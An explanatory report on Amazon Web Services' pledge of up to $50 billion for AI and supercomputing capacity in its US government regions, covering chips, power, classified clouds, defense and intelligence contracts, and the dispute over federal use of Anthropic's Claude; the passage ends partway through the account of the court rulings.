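# Amazon Web Services' pledge of up to $50 billion for US government AI and supercomputing

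## What Amazon promised and where the capacity would go

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out computing power in data centers it owns. On 24 November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion to expand the part of AWS that serves the US government. The money would pay for data centers with nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for AI and high-performance computing (HPC), which runs large simulations and calculations, such as weather forecasts or nuclear models, across many linked processors. Construction would begin in 2026. The capacity would go to three sets of government facilities that AWS already runs: AWS GovCloud (US), for sensitive but unclassified data, and the AWS Secret and AWS Top Secret Regions, for classified data.

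Amazon called the project the first infrastructure purpose-built for government AI and high-performance computing. The Energy Department's laboratories have run purpose-built supercomputers for decades, so Amazon presumably meant the first from a commercial cloud provider.

The announcement also said agencies would be able to use SageMaker AI, Amazon's service for training and customizing models, and Bedrock, its service for running finished models and agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps on their own). The models listed were Amazon's Nova, Anthropic's Claude and "leading open-weights foundation models", meaning models whose makers publish the trained parameters. For hardware, Amazon named its Trainium chips and NVIDIA's chips. Agencies do not need new buildings to use most of the software. In an August 2026 blog post for GovCloud's fifteenth anniversary, AWS (2026) counted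 more than 20 models already available there through Bedrock, including models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The pledge would add the space and chips to run such models at a much larger scale.

Amazon predicted that agencies combining simulation with AI could get results in hours instead of weeks or months, and that software could detect threats in satellite images and sensor data and draft response plans. It offered no measurements to support these predictions. It also tied the investment to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which urges agencies to adopt AI faster.

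### The government regions

An AWS region is a group of data centers that AWS runs as one separate cloud location. Each region contains several Availability Zones with their own buildings, power and network links, so a fire or power cut in one zone leaves the others working. Customers choose the region where their data is stored and their programs run. This choice matters a great deal to governments because the law restricts who may handle some files, and the simplest way to comply is to keep those files in a region where everyone with access to the machines meets the rule. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) lists data handling, isolation from commercial projects and the nationality of employees as the main things that set such facilities apart.

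GovCloud is the least restricted of the three. Only US citizens operate it, on US soil, and its buildings, networks, accounts and permissions are separate from those of AWS's commercial regions. It can hold data covered by the export rules for weapons technology. But it connects to the internet, and agencies run public websites on it. The Census Bureau used GovCloud for the online part of the 2020 census, which received more than seven million visits in one day.

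The Secret and Top Secret Regions have no such connection. A strict air gap means that a network has no link of any kind to the public internet, so an outside attacker has no network route in. Users must connect through the government's own classified networks, and every software update and new AI model has to cross the gap by a controlled transfer. This is slow, and new cloud services tend to reach classified regions later than commercial ones. Customers include the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and defense contractors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025). Under US rules, information is classified as Secret if its disclosure could cause serious damage to national security, and as Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave.

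The Defense Department decides which data may go into which cloud using a scale of Impact Levels (ILs), which rise with the sensitivity of the data. IL4 and IL5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or government policy protects, such as technical drawings of military equipment. IL5 is for the more sensitive part of it. IL6 covers classified data up to Secret. GovCloud is authorized at IL4 and IL5, and the Secret Regions work at IL6. The scale does not cover Top Secret data, and the intelligence agencies approve systems for it under their own directive, ICD 503.

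| Regions | Data they may hold | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| AWS GovCloud (US) | Sensitive but unclassified (IL4 and IL5) | West 2011, East 2018 |
| AWS Secret | Up to Secret (IL6) | First region 2017, Secret-West 2025 |
| AWS Top Secret | Up to Top Secret | East 2014, West between 2018 and 2025 |

AWS built these regions over fourteen years. GovCloud (US-West) opened first, on 16 August 2011. Top Secret-East followed in 2014, and Amazon describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud approved for classified work. The first Secret Region opened in 2017, which allowed AWS to take government data at every level of classification. Since then AWS has mostly been adding a second region of each kind. The Washington Times (2025) reported in June 2025 that Amazon would open the latest, Secret-West, later that year, and AWS (2025) announced in October that it was available. According to Nextgov's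 *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025), having two regions lets agencies spread a system across both so that it survives the loss of one, and keep data closer to its users, which helps when delays of milliseconds matter.

Secret-West opened a month before the $50 billion announcement, and the 1.3 gigawatts would be in addition to its capacity. Amazon spoke of adding data centers across the three existing sets of regions and did not announce a seventh region.

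### What 1.3 gigawatts measures

A gigawatt is a billion watts. The industry measures a data center's size by the electric power it can draw, because power and cooling limit how many chips the building can hold. If two data centers have equal power, one can still be several times faster than the other, depending on the age and type of their chips.

heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* put a typical large data center at 50 to 100 megawatts, which would make the pledge equal to somewhere between 13 and 26 of them. For a government cloud that is enormous. For Amazon it is less so. The company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025 that Amazon had added more than 3.8 gigawatts of capacity in the previous twelve months, a figure from the earnings call that Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings* covered. At that pace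 1.3 gigawatts is about four months of building.

Amazon promised 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity, which consumes electricity. Some press coverage got this backwards, including Route Fifty's *AWS to invest $50B in AI and supercomputing infrastructure for government customers*, which said the investment would add 1.3 gigawatts of "electricity generation". Amazon did not say who would generate the power for the new capacity or how.

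### What Amazon left open

MeriTalk, which covers federal technology, noted at the time that Amazon had given neither locations nor a detailed construction schedule. TechInformed added that there was no timeline for spending the full amount and that site details would follow as projects advance. The announcement includes a 2026 start for construction but no completion date, and Bloomberg Government wrote only that the capacity would "ultimately" reach 1.3 gigawatts. Miller (2025), in *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in AI and Supercomputing for US Government*, mistook the start date for the end date, describing the investment as "aimed for completion by 2026".

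Amazon also did not say how it would divide the capacity among the three sets of regions, which may be the most important gap for anyone judging who benefits. A data center in GovCloud can serve civilian agencies, universities and contractors who hold no clearance, while one in a Top Secret Region serves a much smaller group. Amazon's description would fit an expansion that put nine tenths of its capacity in GovCloud or one that put nine tenths in the air-gapped regions.

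Amazon did not announce a contract, a minimum purchase or the name of an agency that intended to use the new capacity, and the only person it quoted was AWS's own chief executive, Matt Garman. Dave Vellante, an analyst at SiliconANGLE's research arm, called the announcement a "deal", but Amazon was the only party to it. The company described spending its own capital in the expectation that agencies will rent what it builds. Garman has since presented private financing as an advantage of American data centers in general. Garman (2026), in *The race our nation can’t afford to lose*, contrasted them with the interstate highways and wrote that "this buildout is being financed without taxpayer money". That accurately describes who pays for construction, but Amazon would expect to earn its investment back through federal agencies' cloud bills, which are paid with taxpayers' money.

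The words "up to" loosen the pledge further by setting a maximum for the spending but no minimum. Amazon could spend $20 billion and stop without contradicting what it announced about money, though it would probably fall short on the gigawatts, which are qualified only by "nearly". Without a completion date, even that shortfall would be hard to establish, because Amazon could always say that more was on the way. Companies have ordinary reasons to word a pledge this way, since permits, power connections, chip supply and demand from agencies are all uncertain years ahead. Still, headlines that dropped "up to" presented the most Amazon said it would spend as the amount it was expected to spend.

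### The sum beside Amazon's yearly spending

Amazon's capital spending, its outlay on lasting assets such as buildings and servers, has grown so fast that the pledge looks smaller now than it did in November 2025. The company spent $128 billion in 2025. In its first earnings release after the announcement, Amazon (2026) forecast about $200 billion for 2026. The forecast had risen to $220 billion by July, and Jassy kept it there in October, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The total covers robots, semiconductors and satellites as well as data centers, but AWS takes most of it. Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter alone and expects to spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the October earnings call.

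The full $50 billion is a little under a quarter of Amazon's capital spending for 2026, or about two months' worth at the third-quarter rate. It will not all be spent in one year. If Amazon spread it evenly over five years (a period chosen only for illustration), it would spend $10 billion a year, less than 5% of the 2026 total.

Amazon apparently hasn't said whether the pledge falls within those totals. The highlights of the February release listed dozens of items, including a satellite antenna and a new Kindle, but not the government expansion. Data centers and servers that a company builds or buys for itself normally count as capital spending, and Amazon's forecast covers the whole company, so any such spending on the government expansion in 2026 should be part of the $220 billion. Nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the pledge increased the budget or just covers building that AWS would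 have done anyway.

Memory chips have become more expensive since the announcement. Jassy blamed their price for the $20 billion increase in July, as Fortune (2026) reported, and if government data centers face the same prices, $50 billion buys less hardware than when Amazon chose the figure. Amazon has not revised the sum or the gigawatts. Capacity is also scarce. Jassy said in July that Amazon would not have enough to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027, so government regions have to compete for chips with commercial customers who are ready to pay at once. All this building has also left Amazon spending more cash than it brings in. Amazon (2026) reported that its free cash flow (the cash left over from its operations after it pays for property and equipment) had gone from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion over twelve months. These pressures don't mean that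 Amazon will cut the government expansion, but the pledge has no minimum and no deadline, so it would be easy to cut if Amazon needed to save money.

### Where construction stands in December 2026

Amazon said it would break ground in 2026. As of early December it had not publicly confirmed that work had begun, and no site for the expansion had appeared in company statements, earnings reports or local news.

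This is weaker evidence of delay than it would be for an ordinary building project, because Amazon may never name its classified sites. When Secret-West opened, AWS said only that it was in "the western U.S." Ground could already have been broken on a Secret or Top Secret data center without any public notice. Amazon does publicize its ordinary projects. In June 2026 it announced a $10 billion campus in Missouri, together with improvements to nearby roads and water infrastructure, as Obando (2026) reported in *Amazon plans $10B Missouri data center campus*. Before the pledge, it had committed about $30 billion across North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Nothing public ties any of these projects to the government expansion. A large addition to GovCloud would be harder to miss than a classified site, since the region is unclassified and a big data center needs local permits and a power connection.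 It would also face a warier public. Garman counted more than 100 proposed moratoriums on data centers across the country in October.

Amazon's wording of the pledge has since varied slightly. On 30 June 2026, in a summary of its public-sector conference in Washington, Amazon referred to "the $50 billion infrastructure expansion we announced last fall", omitting "up to". The passage was about a new program of cloud credits for intelligence agencies. In the GovCloud anniversary post in August, AWS again wrote of "an up to $50 billion" expansion and called it the largest federal technology investment in its history, but did not mention construction. Also in August, Amazon and NVIDIA announced a plan to put 100,000 NVIDIA chips on secure infrastructure for work at IL6 and above. This may be the same project, but the companies did not connect it with the $50 billion or with any site.

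In the most recent and most commercial reference, its GovCloud newsletter for the second half of October, AWS (2026) named the investment "U.S. Federal Supercomputing on AWS" and still described the amount as "up to" $50 billion. It invited agencies, national laboratories, universities and contractors to its booth at a supercomputing conference in Chicago in November to learn how to reserve "pods", its term for blocks of government AI and HPC capacity. AWS was therefore seeking customers before it had publicly shown them a building. It did not say in the invitation whether the pods would be in new or existing data centers.

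## The chips and what 1.3 gigawatts can hold

Amazon named its own Trainium chips and NVIDIA's for the expansion. Both are accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once, which is most of what an AI model needs. The choice between them will largely determine how much computing fits into 1.3 gigawatts.

### Trainium and NVIDIA

Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, designs Trainium. The current generation, Trainium3, became generally available in December 2025. AWS wires up to 144 of the chips into an UltraServer, a group of servers connected so closely that software can treat them as one machine. SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings sovereign AI on-prem with new AI Factories* (2025) reports that Trainium3 UltraServers have up to 4.4 times the computing performance of Trainium2 and four times the energy efficiency.

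On 1 December 2026 AWS added Trainium3SR, a variant for running trained models. A language model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which requires constantly reading from memory. Trainium3SR runs the first stage on Trainium3 and the second on a new chip with built-in memory, so data travels almost no distance. According to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026), Amazon's Ergo model writes 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the two chips together. So far AWS offers Trainium3SR only in a limited preview.

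Trainium4 should follow in the second half of 2027. AWS will be able to link up to 1,152 of the chips in one system, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report from AWS's annual re:Invent conference. Garman said there that each chip would have ten times the computing performance of Trainium3 and twice the power efficiency (Haranas, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, 2026). Power efficiency matters more for the government expansion because, if power is the limit, a gigawatt of Trainium4 does about twice the work of a gigawatt of Trainium3.

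NVIDIA's accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units). The relevant generations are Blackwell, whose main chip is the B200; Blackwell Ultra, with the B300; and Rubin, the newest. Most accelerator software targets NVIDIA's chips, so an agency can usually run existing code on them with little change, while code for Trainium has to go through Amazon's own tools.

Trainium's attraction is price. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Trainium3 gives more performance per dollar than NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell Ultra system, on a public benchmark for running models. Amazon also avoids paying NVIDIA's profit margin when it uses its own chips. It therefore has a reason to put as much Trainium into government data centers as its customers will accept.

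AWS connects servers of both kinds with the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), its own high-speed networking, and groups them into UltraClusters. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* describes clusters of tens of thousands of Trainium chips on a single network. When a large model is trained, thousands of chips each work on part of the job and must combine their results after every step, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle. Later Trainium chips will also support NVLink Fusion, an NVIDIA technology for linking chips at close range, which Amazon says will let Trainium and NVIDIA GPUs share a common rack design.

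### What government customers can already rent

Agencies could rent modern NVIDIA chips without waiting for new buildings. The B300 reached GovCloud's eastern region in April 2026, according to *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the AWS GovCloud (US-East)* (2026), a repost of AWS's notice. AWS brought the B200 to the western region on 6 May (AWS, 2026) and to the eastern region in June. Customers rent these chips in servers that hold eight each. AWS did not plan to break ground on the expansion until 2026, so these servers are almost certainly in data centers that already existed.

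| Chip | Status on AWS | In GovCloud |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | Available | West since May 2026, East since June 2026 |
| NVIDIA B300 | Available | East since April 2026 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | Launched 1 December 2026 | Not announced |
| Trainium3 | Available since December 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Trainium4 | Due in the second half of 2027 | Not announced |

Amazon's announcement promised agencies "expanded access" to Trainium, which suggests that they already had some, but it is hard to establish whether the chip is available in the government regions. The lists of new features in AWS's GovCloud newsletters from early June, early July, early August and late October 2026 include no launch of Trainium servers. The closest entry, from June, lists new Trainium support in Amazon ECS Managed Instances, a service for running packaged software, and marks it as applying to both GovCloud regions.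 The newsletter compiles general release notes, so the entry may mean only that the software is ready for the chips. No public notice places Trainium in the Secret or Top Secret Regions either, though AWS discloses much less about those.

### Why a good AI chip can be a poor simulation chip

Amazon intends the new capacity for both AI and HPC, which have different hardware requirements, starting with numerical precision. Simulation programs traditionally store each fractional number in 64 bits, a format known as double precision, which gives about 16 significant digits. A program that simulates air flowing over a wing calculates the state of the air at one moment, uses the result to calculate the next, and may repeat this millions of times. Small rounding errors can build up until the answer is useless.

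Neural networks tolerate rounding errors much better. Each output comes from adding up a huge number of rough contributions, and many models still work well with 4-bit numbers (a format called FP4), which can take at most 16 different values. Short numbers need less memory and circuitry, so chip designers have been devoting more and more of the chip to them.

This makes the headline performance figures misleading for anyone who runs simulations. AWS (2026) says the B300 has 1.5 times the computing speed of the B200, but that figure is for FP4. The B300 is far slower in double precision. NVIDIA's specifications list about 296 trillion double-precision operations a second for an eight-GPU B200 system and about 10 trillion for an eight-GPU B300 system. An agency that upgraded from B200s to B300s in GovCloud could find that its traditional simulations ran more slowly.

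Trainium is an even worse fit. AWS documents no number format for it above 32 bits, and Xie and colleagues, who tested the chip's components, describe it as "built from the ground up for ML [machine learning] workloads". Some simulations tolerate 32 bits, however, and programmers can combine several low-precision operations to get a high-precision result, though this is slower. Researchers can also run a precise simulation many times and train an AI model on the results to approximate it quickly. Trainium could train and run that model well, but other hardware would have to run the original simulation.

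Newer NVIDIA chips remain a serious option for this work. Los Alamos National Laboratory has chosen NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, which combines Rubin GPUs with Vera processors, for a machine called Mission. NVIDIA (2025) expects Mission to be operational in late 2027 and to run classified applications for the agency that manages the nuclear weapons stockpile.

Many simulations run on ordinary processors (CPUs) instead of accelerators. CPUs cope better with programs that take many different paths depending on the data. AWS has rented out CPU servers suited to simulation in GovCloud since at least October 2023, when it introduced a type with EFA networking at up to 100 gigabits a second (AWS 2023). A B300 server has 64 times as much network bandwidth, but a simulation may not benefit much from it. A typical simulation divides space into blocks, gives each processor one block, and has neighbors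 exchange values along their borders at every step. These messages are small and frequent, so delay matters more than bandwidth. AI training moves much larger amounts of data at a time.

Los Alamos chose InfiniBand, a network known for its low delay, for Mission. AWS relies on EFA and has been improving its message rate, which simulations depend on. Its latest networking card, Nitro v7, can pass ten times as many messages a second as the previous version, according to Haranas. AWS has not said how it will divide the 1.3 gigawatts between CPUs, GPUs and Trainium. A laboratory that wants to run simulations would need to know this to judge how much of the expansion it could use.

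### Reserving a pod

AWS plans to offer the mixture in the pods it advertised in October. It scheduled a session on the pods' technical details for 17 November at the Chicago conference, and a short talk on its government AI and HPC offerings for 3 December at re:Invent. It has apparently published nothing from either about a pod's size, price or minimum term, so for now an interested agency has to ask AWS's sales staff.

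GovCloud customers can already make smaller reservations. Since 12 June 2026, they have been able to book NVIDIA servers through Capacity Blocks. A customer can reserve between one and 64 servers for up to six months, booking up to eight weeks ahead (AWS, 2026). The western and eastern regions both offer B200s, and the eastern region also offers B300s. The largest booking is 512 GPUs, enough to customize a large model or train a modest one.

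AWS's Parallel Computing Service makes such a reservation look familiar to scientists because it runs Slurm, a program that many supercomputer centers use to queue jobs and assign them to machines. Abdol-Hamid and Bush explain in *Announcing Capacity Blocks support for AWS Parallel Computing Service* that customers can use Slurm to schedule work on reserved GPUs or Trainium chips. In August AWS listed the service as within the scope of FedRAMP, the government's security approval program for cloud services, which removed one obstacle to agencies using it.

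Pods are presumably meant to be much bigger than 512 GPUs. At its Washington conference in June, AWS held a session titled "Build an integrated AI and HPC leadership-class supercomputer in weeks". "Leadership-class" is the Energy Department's term for its largest research machines, which have tens of thousands of accelerators. If AWS can assemble a comparable machine in weeks, that would be a big advantage over buying a supercomputer, which usually takes years. But it could do so only if it had already built the data center and installed the chips.

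### The plan for 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs

AWS and NVIDIA made the most specific hardware commitment for classified work on 26 August 2026, when they said they would build "AI factories" for the US government, with 100,000 GPUs for work at IL6 and above. They also announced that AWS would add 2 million NVIDIA GPUs to its data centers worldwide in 2027 and 2028, on top of more than a million it had planned to start adding in 2026.

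Edwards (2026), in *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*, presents the government share as part of the larger expansion, which would make it 5% of the 2 million GPUs. Edwards lists the expansion's chips as Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra, but the companies did not say which of them the government would get. They also named no sites and gave no separate delivery date for the government share.

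There is a good case that these GPUs count toward the $50 billion, though neither company has connected the two. Amazon had already promised NVIDIA hardware for its Secret and Top Secret Regions, and it would be strange to plan two separate expansions of the same regions. But Amazon left the $50 billion out of its own account of the NVIDIA plan, even though it has mentioned the sum at almost every opportunity in its government marketing.

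In the August plan, "AI factories" seems to have NVIDIA's looser meaning of data centers devoted to AI, rather than referring to AWS AI Factories, a product that AWS launched in December 2025. A customer for that product provides the building, the electricity and the network connection, and AWS installs and runs the equipment there, with either Trainium or NVIDIA chips, as something like a private AWS region. Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* treats the product and the $50 billion expansion as separate announcements, and Amazon said the GPUs in the August plan would run on AWS's own secure infrastructure. An AI Factory in a Defense Department building would use the department's power, so it would not count toward the 1.3 gigawatts that Amazon promised to build.

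The Energy Department is planning a system with the same number of chips, Solstice, which is to have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. The department is developing it with NVIDIA and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. NVIDIA announced it in October 2025, four weeks before Amazon's pledge, as the department's largest AI supercomputer. Solstice is a single machine for research, while AWS's GPUs would serve classified work, probably at several sites, and agencies would rent portions of them. An AWS customer therefore may not be able to run a job as large as Solstice's biggest.

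NVIDIA credits Solstice and a smaller companion, Equinox, with a combined 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance" (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). That is 20 quadrillion operations a second for each GPU, around 500 times a B200's double-precision speed. The standard rankings measure traditional supercomputers in double precision, so their speeds can't be compared with figures like these.

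### How far the money and the power go

By Amazon's figures, spending $50 billion on 1.3 gigawatts comes to roughly $38 billion per gigawatt. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to NVIDIA. At that price, 1.3 gigawatts would cost $65 billion to $78 billion.

Huang benefits when customers expect to spend a lot, but the gap is still wide. If Amazon filled the new data centers with NVIDIA chips at Huang's prices, it would have about $3 billion per gigawatt left for buildings, power equipment and cooling, which is far too little. The most likely explanation is that Amazon plans to use a lot of Trainium, which it gets at cost. It may also have counted only part of the equipment, or expected to fill the buildings gradually. The estimate can't show which explanation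 is right, and it relies on spending of "up to" $50 billion and capacity of "nearly" 1.3 gigawatts.

By a similar estimate, the 100,000 GPUs would use about 14% of the 1.3 gigawatts. NVIDIA specifies a maximum draw of about 14.3 kilowatts for the DGX B200, its own eight-GPU server, or 1.8 kilowatts per GPU including the rest of the server. That comes to about 180 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs. Adding a quarter for cooling and other equipment raises the share to around 17%. Rubin chips draw more power than the B200, but even if they needed twice as much, all 100,000 would use only about a third of the promised capacity. At $38 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, the 180 megawatts would cost between $7 billion and $11 billion.

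The NVIDIA plan, if it is part of the pledge, probably accounts for a minority of it, and most of the capacity has no announced hardware. If all the capacity went to B200s, with the same allowance for cooling, 1.3 gigawatts would support close to 600,000 GPUs, nearly six times as many as Solstice. The real number will depend on the mix of chips and on whether the 1.3 gigawatts includes power for cooling, which Amazon has not specified.

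### Finding the electricity

Data centers running at a constant 1.3 gigawatts would use about as much electricity in a year as a million American homes. Power may well limit the expansion more than chips or money. In much of the country, developers wait years to connect a large data center to the grid while the utility studies the effect and builds new lines and substations. The trade publication TeckNexus listed these waits among the main risks to the project, along with limits on cooling water and long waits for transformers. It expected long-term power contracts and grid upgrades to determine the timing.

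Amazon is spreading the capacity over three sets of regions, so it does not need to find all the power in one place. But it has less choice of location than it would with an ordinary AI campus, which a company can put wherever electricity is plentiful. AWS keeps the data centers of a region within about 100 kilometers of each other so that data can pass between them quickly. If Amazon is expanding its existing regions, as it said, most of the new buildings would have to go near the old ones, where it may already be competing with other data centers for power. The classified sites also need staff with security clearances within commuting distance.

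Trainium might ease a shortage of NVIDIA chips, as TeckNexus suggested, but it would not shorten the wait for a grid connection. Amazon has not publicly addressed these concerns for the government expansion. It has not named a utility, power plant or electricity contract for the expansion, or said how much of the 1.3 gigawatts already has a grid connection.

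## Intelligence agencies, the military and defense contractors

Any capacity Amazon adds to its classified regions will serve a small group of customers. AWS's Top Secret cloud is mainly for the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Secret Regions also serve civilian agencies and defense contractors.

### Forecasts and confirmed uses

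Besides the automatic analysis of satellite images and sensor data, Amazon forecast that researchers would process decades of global security data in real time, and that the investment would help with cybersecurity and developing autonomous systems. In June 2026 it added the example of engineers training models on sensitive operational information, but it named no agency doing any of these things.

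Officials have confirmed more ordinary uses. According to Amazon's account of a speech by the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, the agency's analysts use language models to do repetitive tasks, find intelligence they might otherwise miss and translate material that would have taken hundreds of hours. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and that the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude Gov for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, though this doesn't prove that it did so. The order also cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying Mythos, a model Anthropic was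 offering for cyber defense, in April 2026.

These examples show that the agencies want AI, but they are weaker evidence that the agencies need another 1.3 gigawatts. All the examples run on existing capacity, and most involve running finished models, which usually takes far less computing power than training large new ones.

### Credits for moving intelligence work to AWS

Many intelligence agencies still run programs on their own servers. On 30 June 2026 AWS offered them up to $1 billion in cloud credits, which are discounts on future bills, to move those programs to its cloud by October 2030. It calls the offer the Intelligence Community Accelerated Modernization Framework. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* reports that all 18 intelligence agencies can use it through C2E, their existing cloud contract.

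AWS ties the credits to migration milestones rather than signed contracts, according to Channel Dive, so an agency earns them only after it has moved a qualifying workload (a program and its data). AWS has also offered to pay part of the cost of moving and to do the engineering until an agency's most important programs are running in AWS's cloud, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *AWS Seeks to Remove the Friction Around Government AI Adoption*. AWS has apparently not published which workloads qualify or how many credits each would earn. Under a similar program described in AWS's *Government Accelerator Initiatives*, an agency with an existing contract certifies that it has reached certain milestones, and AWS then distributes the credits.

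Amazon says that Ratcliffe, speaking at the Washington conference where AWS announced the program, confirmed that the CIA would use the credits to strengthen the foundations of its entire IT system. GovCIO Media's *5 Takeaways from AWS Summit 2026*, which covers the speech independently, doesn't mention the credits. It reports that Ratcliffe described a new office to deal with companies, a push to integrate the agency's data, and a cut in the time it takes to buy technology from nearly three years to about six months. (Amazon gives the old figure as 12 to 24 months.) Because Ratcliffe spoke publicly at Amazon's own event, there is little reason to doubt that the CIA intends to use the program, but planning to take the discount doesn't commit the agency to spending any particular amount.

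Amazon linked the credits to the $50 billion expansion, writing that together they reinforce its commitment to provide the infrastructure and "economics needed to modernize at scale". It did not say that the migrated workloads would run in the new data centers. The connection makes commercial sense because each program that moves becomes a paying customer for capacity that Amazon has to fill. But the credits are small compared with the expansion. Spread evenly until October 2030, $1 billion comes to roughly $230 million a year for all 18 agencies combined.

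Channel Dive says it is unclear whether the credits will change what agencies do, because classified systems can be slow to modernize. An agency that doesn't reach its milestones by the deadline would have paid for much of a migration without the discount.

### Secret Cloud for Industry

A defense contractor that designs a weapon often needs its own computers for classified work, separate from those of the agency that hired it. Contractors generally had to buy the hardware, install it in a secure facility and maintain it themselves. Amazon says this takes months, requires a lot of capital and makes it hard to adopt generative AI.

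AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which became available on 30 June 2026, lets contractors rent this computing in the Secret Region instead. Dave Levy, the head of AWS's public-sector business, said each contractor gets "their own tenancy", MeriTalk reported. A tenancy is a walled-off part of a shared system where the customer controls the accounts, data and permissions. Contractors reach it over a private connection from their existing secure facilities. AWS says a new environment takes days to set up.

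Two defense agencies had to agree to this. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides the military's networks, provisionally authorized the service at Impact Level 6 (IL6). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors' security, approves each company's system under the rules it already applies to classified computers at company sites.

Amazon describes each environment as "physically and logically isolated" but also says it runs on the same infrastructure the Defense Department uses. The company has not publicly explained how far the physical separation goes. The service will use more capacity if each contractor needs dedicated servers than if AWS can move spare servers between customers.

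Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to run classified work on the service. Its first workload runs in Secret-East, currently the only region that offers the service. Without the service, the workload would have required months of hardware procurement. The companies did not disclose the workload's purpose or size. To attract more users, AWS is offering a total of up to $20 million in credits over three years to contractors, federally funded research centers, software vendors and systems integrators. The service handles work only up to the Secret level, so contractors cannot use it for Top Secret work.

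### The contracts and what they commit the government to buy

The intelligence agencies and the military buy cloud services through a few large contracts. The CIA signed the first, C2S, with AWS alone in 2013. In 2020 it replaced C2S with C2E, which has five suppliers.

| Contract | Buyer | Ceiling | Suppliers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2S | CIA, for all intelligence agencies | $600 million | AWS | Signed 2013, replaced by C2E |
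| C2E | CIA, for all intelligence agencies | Not published | AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | Active |
| Wild and Stormy | NSA | Reportedly $10 billion | AWS | Awarded |
| JWCC | Defense Department | $9 billion, shared | AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Runs to 2028 |
| JWCC UCM Core | Defense Department | $21.6 billion, shared | Not yet announced | Offers were due 6 October 2026 |

The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) is the military's main cloud contract. ITPro's *Tech giants to share $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract* describes it as four contracts with one shared ceiling. These are indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, in which the government agrees terms in advance and then orders what it needs. It can order up to the ceiling, but the minimum it must order is usually tiny. MeriTalk's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders* puts total orders from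 all four suppliers at more than $3.9 billion by the last fiscal year. In AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud*, the contract's program manager says that most of the work is at IL5 and IL6 and that an order takes 45 business days on average to award.

In September 2026 DISA invited offers for a successor, JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace (UCM) Core. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies could order from it for ten years, at every classification level from unclassified to Top Secret. DISA plans to choose several large cloud companies but has apparently not announced them yet.

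None of these contracts is known to commit the government to buy the capacity Amazon has promised. JWCC, C2E and Wild and Stormy all predate the pledge. UCM Core is open to Amazon's competitors, and its ceiling, like JWCC's, is not a guaranteed amount. An agency could use any of the active contracts to order capacity in the new data centers once they open, and Amazon is presumably counting on this. No agency has publicly placed such an order yet, though an intelligence agency could do so in secret.

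Military spending at anything like the current rate would not pay for the expansion. Even if AWS won every dollar of UCM Core, it would collect $21.6 billion over ten years, less than half of the $50 billion, and it would also have to pay for staff and electricity. The expansion could still be a good investment, because Amazon can also sell the capacity to intelligence agencies, civilian agencies and contractors.

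### Whether agencies can still use Claude

Amazon's pledge listed Anthropic's Claude among the models that agencies would get. The Defense Department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, three months after the pledge, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and in early March the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

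Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". It also found that Trump's order was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, and ruled that an injunction should stop the agencies involved from carrying it out. The court left the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

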